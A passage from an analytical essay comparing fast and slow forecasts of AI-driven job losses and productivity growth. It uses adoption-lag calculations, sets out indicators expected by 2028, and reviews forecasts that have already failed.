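Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". In its scenario, the United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and unemployment reaches 10.2% in June 2028. Failing loans to software companies and doubts about the mortgages of once well-paid workers then worsen the crisis.

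The essay's example is a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. This works only if the company can maintain its output while spending 30% less on staff. Klarna and Salesforce managed cuts of that size in customer service, but few companies have done so across all their office work.

Even if the company succeeds and its wage bill falls by $30 million, AI suppliers get half of that money and the company keeps the other half. If the workers would have spent 90% of their pay and the new recipients spend 50% of it, total spending falls by $12 million. If the recipients invest the rest in data centres or factories, total spending doesn't fall. The loop therefore depends on how much of the savings the recipients neither spend nor invest, as well as on how fast firms adopt AI.

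Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply within days. Fortune (2026) names Frank Flight as its author. The firm trades in the markets the essay moved, though it would not obviously gain from either view. It states that the reply is not investment research.

Its main argument is that self-improving AI will not necessarily spread faster through the economy. Adoption follows an S-curve, integration costs money, and regulation and diminishing returns eventually slow adoption. Computing power also becomes expensive if everyone wants it, and firms won't replace a worker with a program that costs more.

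The argument that computing costs will delay automation is weaker than it looks. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a task would need about 1/23 as much computing after three years, so the price of computing would have to rise about 23-fold for the task to cost as much as it does today. High demand for computing could still delay automation of the hardest tasks, which need much more of it.

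Citadel Securities also points out that national accounts have to balance. If output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it. This is a good objection to the idea of a long boom in output with collapsing demand. But the balance doesn't determine who receives the income, so GDP could rise while many office workers became much poorer. GDP can also fall while the accounts balance, as it does in Citrini's scenario from 2027.

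Finally, the reply claims that a lasting fall in demand would require AI to replace nearly all labour, with little government response or new investment. But unemployment could reach 10% long before AI replaced that much labour. A rise from 4.3% to 10.2% would put about 10 million more Americans out of work, equal to roughly 6% of all jobs.

### Why others expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is the most detailed case for slow change. They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They don't expect a laboratory breakthrough to transform the economy quickly, because each stage from invention to diffusion has its own speed limits. In medicine or transport, for example, a mistake can kill someone, so firms and regulators want evidence from limited use before they allow wider use. Collecting that evidence takes time, however capable the model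 is.

They also argue that competition can hurt firms that move too fast, as when Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi projects after serious accidents while Waymo, with a better safety record, kept growing. They expect people to spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and checking it, and they expect firms to keep control over AI because losing control is bad for business.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of AGI, and that this AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such an AGI is close and whether anyone would let it act without supervision.

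In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a different method and also estimated a small effect. About 20% of work tasks are exposed to AI, and he assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. If AI cuts the cost of the automated tasks by about 14.4%, total factor productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over the decade.

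This estimate depends heavily on what AI could do in 2024. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the savings come from early experiments with tools that assisted workers. If it became profitable to automate every exposed task, and the saving per task doubled, the gain would be nearly 6% over the same decade. That is still below the fast forecasts, but it would add more than half a percentage point to annual growth.

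Economists as a group are closer to the slow side. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected annual US growth of about 2.5%. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected it to eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. In Citrini's scenario, about as many people lose their jobs by June 2028.

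### How quickly firms would have to adopt

The forecasts are easier to compare when converted to adoption lags. Suppose that each year, the same fraction of firms that haven't yet adopted AI does so. If the mean lag is L years, the share that has adopted after t years is 1 − e^(−t/L).

| Mean lag | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| 15 years | 18% | 28% | 49% |
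| 45 years | 6% | 11% | 20% |

Adoption here must mean that a firm reorganises and needs fewer people, because buying a chatbot would not produce the job losses in the fast forecasts. We can solve the formula for the mean lag that each forecast requires.

| Forecast | Assumption about adopters | Mean lag needed |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Use AI as soon as it pays | 0 years |
| Citrini, 10.2% unemployment by June 2028 | Cut 30% of office jobs, and half of those displaced find other work | 1.3 years |
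| Citrini, as above | Cut 30% of office jobs, and nobody finds other work | 4 years |
| Amodei, half of entry-level office jobs in five years | Cut 70% of these jobs | 4 years |
| Amodei, as above | Cut all of these jobs | 7 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, decades | Half of firms reorganise in 20 years | 29 years |
| Acemoglu, 23% of exposed tasks in ten years | Automate all their exposed tasks | 38 years |

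The Citrini rows use the essay's assumption that office jobs make up half of US employment, or about 80 million jobs. *AI 2027* has no row because it gives no unemployment figure. It assumes hardly any lag for its robot factories, but only inside the new zones.

Citrini's scenario and the slowest, five-year version of Amodei's forecast require firms to adopt AI at similar speeds if adopters make deep cuts. If adopters in Amodei's forecast cut only half of their entry-level jobs, every firm would have to adopt within the five years. The depth of the cuts therefore matters as much as the speed of adoption.

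The 2026 data point to much longer lags. Last winter, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, 18% of US businesses used AI, which corresponds to a mean lag of about 16 years. Only about 6.5% of US businesses had both adopted AI and changed something about their business, which corresponds to a lag of about 46 years.

Both figures probably overstate the remaining delay. Adoption speeds up early in an S-curve, and the rise in the Census figures over the past year implies a lag of about ten years for firms that don't yet use AI. A chatbot from 2022 also couldn't replace a clerk, so the years before capable agents arrived are weak evidence of how long firms will take to use them.

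Rinehart (2026) gave the Senate banking committee an example of this second problem. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. The first tractors suited narrow uses for which farmers already had the other equipment. Corn growers needed a tractor that could pass between rows of growing plants. Their delay came partly from the tractor itself, and a different design ended it.

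### What could release several brakes at once

If AI could plan and carry out a reorganisation, it would shorten the lag for firms that already want to change. Citrini imagines OpenAI's engineers using AI tools to replace a company's software supplier, and in *AI 2027* the AI eventually manages the work itself. But the parts of a reorganisation that AI doesn't speed up would still limit its pace. Suppose a project takes five years, with three spent on analysis, software and writing procedures, and two on decisions, training and negotiations with staff. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 2.3 years.

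New firms can avoid even that delay. Suppose entrants built around AI have 1% of a market and double their share every year, reaching 32% after five years. If the mean lag for established firms is 15 years, 28% of them have adopted by then. Firms organised around AI would then serve 51% of the market, the same share as if there were no entrants and established firms had a mean lag of seven years. An adoption curve for existing firms would leave out more than half of this change because it doesn't count entrants.

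Entrants can grow this fast only where they don't need assets that are slow to build. A bookkeeping firm could perhaps double every year for five years. A new boiler company would run out of technicians, and a new delivery company would face the same difficulties as DoorDash's other would-be rivals.

Competition could also force slow firms to hurry. If a repair costs the boiler company $190 and sells for $200, a rival that cuts its costs by 15% could charge $180 and still make a bigger profit. The boiler company would lose $10 a repair if it matched that price, so it would have to reorganise quickly or close. But if the rival's technicians are already fully booked, it can't take on more customers and has no reason to cut its price, so the shortage of technicians protects the slow firm as well as the technicians.

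All three changes depend on AI that works without close checking, so one much better model could start them all at once. This is the strongest reason to doubt forecasts based on past lags. Earlier technologies such as the electric motor did not redesign factories, found competing firms or get cheaper and more capable every few months. With these changes, reorganisation would delay displacement less, and incumbents' software and call centres would become less useful. The changes would do little to speed up building depots, getting permits or training gas engineers, unless robots or AI instructions replaced much of that training.

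We would therefore expect a fast change to begin in offices, at companies that sell files, advice or software. Much of their spending goes to salaries, their customers can switch by email, and a new competitor needs little beyond computers and a reputation. A recession could speed this up, because firms tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns.

### What each side should expect by 2028

By late 2028 the forecasts should differ enough for ordinary statistics to separate some of them.

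| Measure | Latest figure | If the fast side is right | If the slow side is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.3% in early 2026 | Above 10% (Citrini) | Little change without an ordinary recession |
| Shortfall of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | 19% in June 2026 | About 40% (Amodei) | 30% or less |
| Businesses that say AI cut their total employment in the past six months | 2.0% | 6% to 7% | 1% to 3% |
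| New robots worldwide | 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 | A million a month (*AI 2027*) | Under a million a year |

The figure for young workers assumes that Amodei's five years began in May 2025 and that losses rise steadily to one half. At its recent pace, the shortfall would reach about 30% at the end of 2028 and 36% by mid-2030, a serious loss for young people but less than Amodei forecast.

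The third row assumes that firms start reorganising around AI now and report job cuts when they do. A mean lag of five years gives 6% to 7% in a six-month period two years from now, and lags of 15 to 45 years give 1% to 3%. The robot forecast is the least fair test of the fast forecasts, because the *AI 2027* team now thinks the world is moving more slowly than its scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, production would reach a million robots a month around 2030.

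Few job losses in 2028 would not be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of complements either if AI still could not do most office work reliably. Their view would have stronger support if office employment barely changed even though AI agents could do the work cheaply, without supervision and to a professional standard.

### Predictions that have already failed

Fast forecasters have mostly been wrong about what happens outside AI companies. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. AI did come to write most of the code at leading AI companies, but by that September it was not writing 90% of code across the software industry. Geoffrey Hinton made the same mistake in 2016 when he advised that people stop training radiologists. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar mistake when he expected a 15-hour working week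 by the early twenty-first century. Citadel Securities notes that he was right about rising productivity but underestimated how much more people would want to buy.

The AI Futures Project lists what it got wrong in *AI 2027*. Its largest error was about public opinion, since the survey it had chosen showed no increase in how much people cared about AI. In the scenario, China merged its AI companies' research into a state-led project by mid-2026, which has not happened. The project has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

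Some of the dates in Citrini's essay have passed, though they are not predictions. The essay describes output per hour growing in 2026 at rates not seen since the 1950s, but actual growth has been slower than during the computer boom.

Slow forecasters have more often underestimated AI or how much people would use it. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%. In February 2026 Citadel Securities described daily use of AI at work as "unexpectedly stable" and saw this as evidence against imminent displacement. By the third quarter, daily use in Gallup's survey had doubled since mid-2025.

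Acemoglu's estimate may also prove too low well before its ten years are up. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI was saving 1.4% of work hours by late 2024. Labour is a little under 60% of costs, so if workers had turned all of that saved time into output, productivity would have risen by about 0.8%, already more than Acemoglu expected by 2034. The productivity statistics are too noisy to show whether they did.
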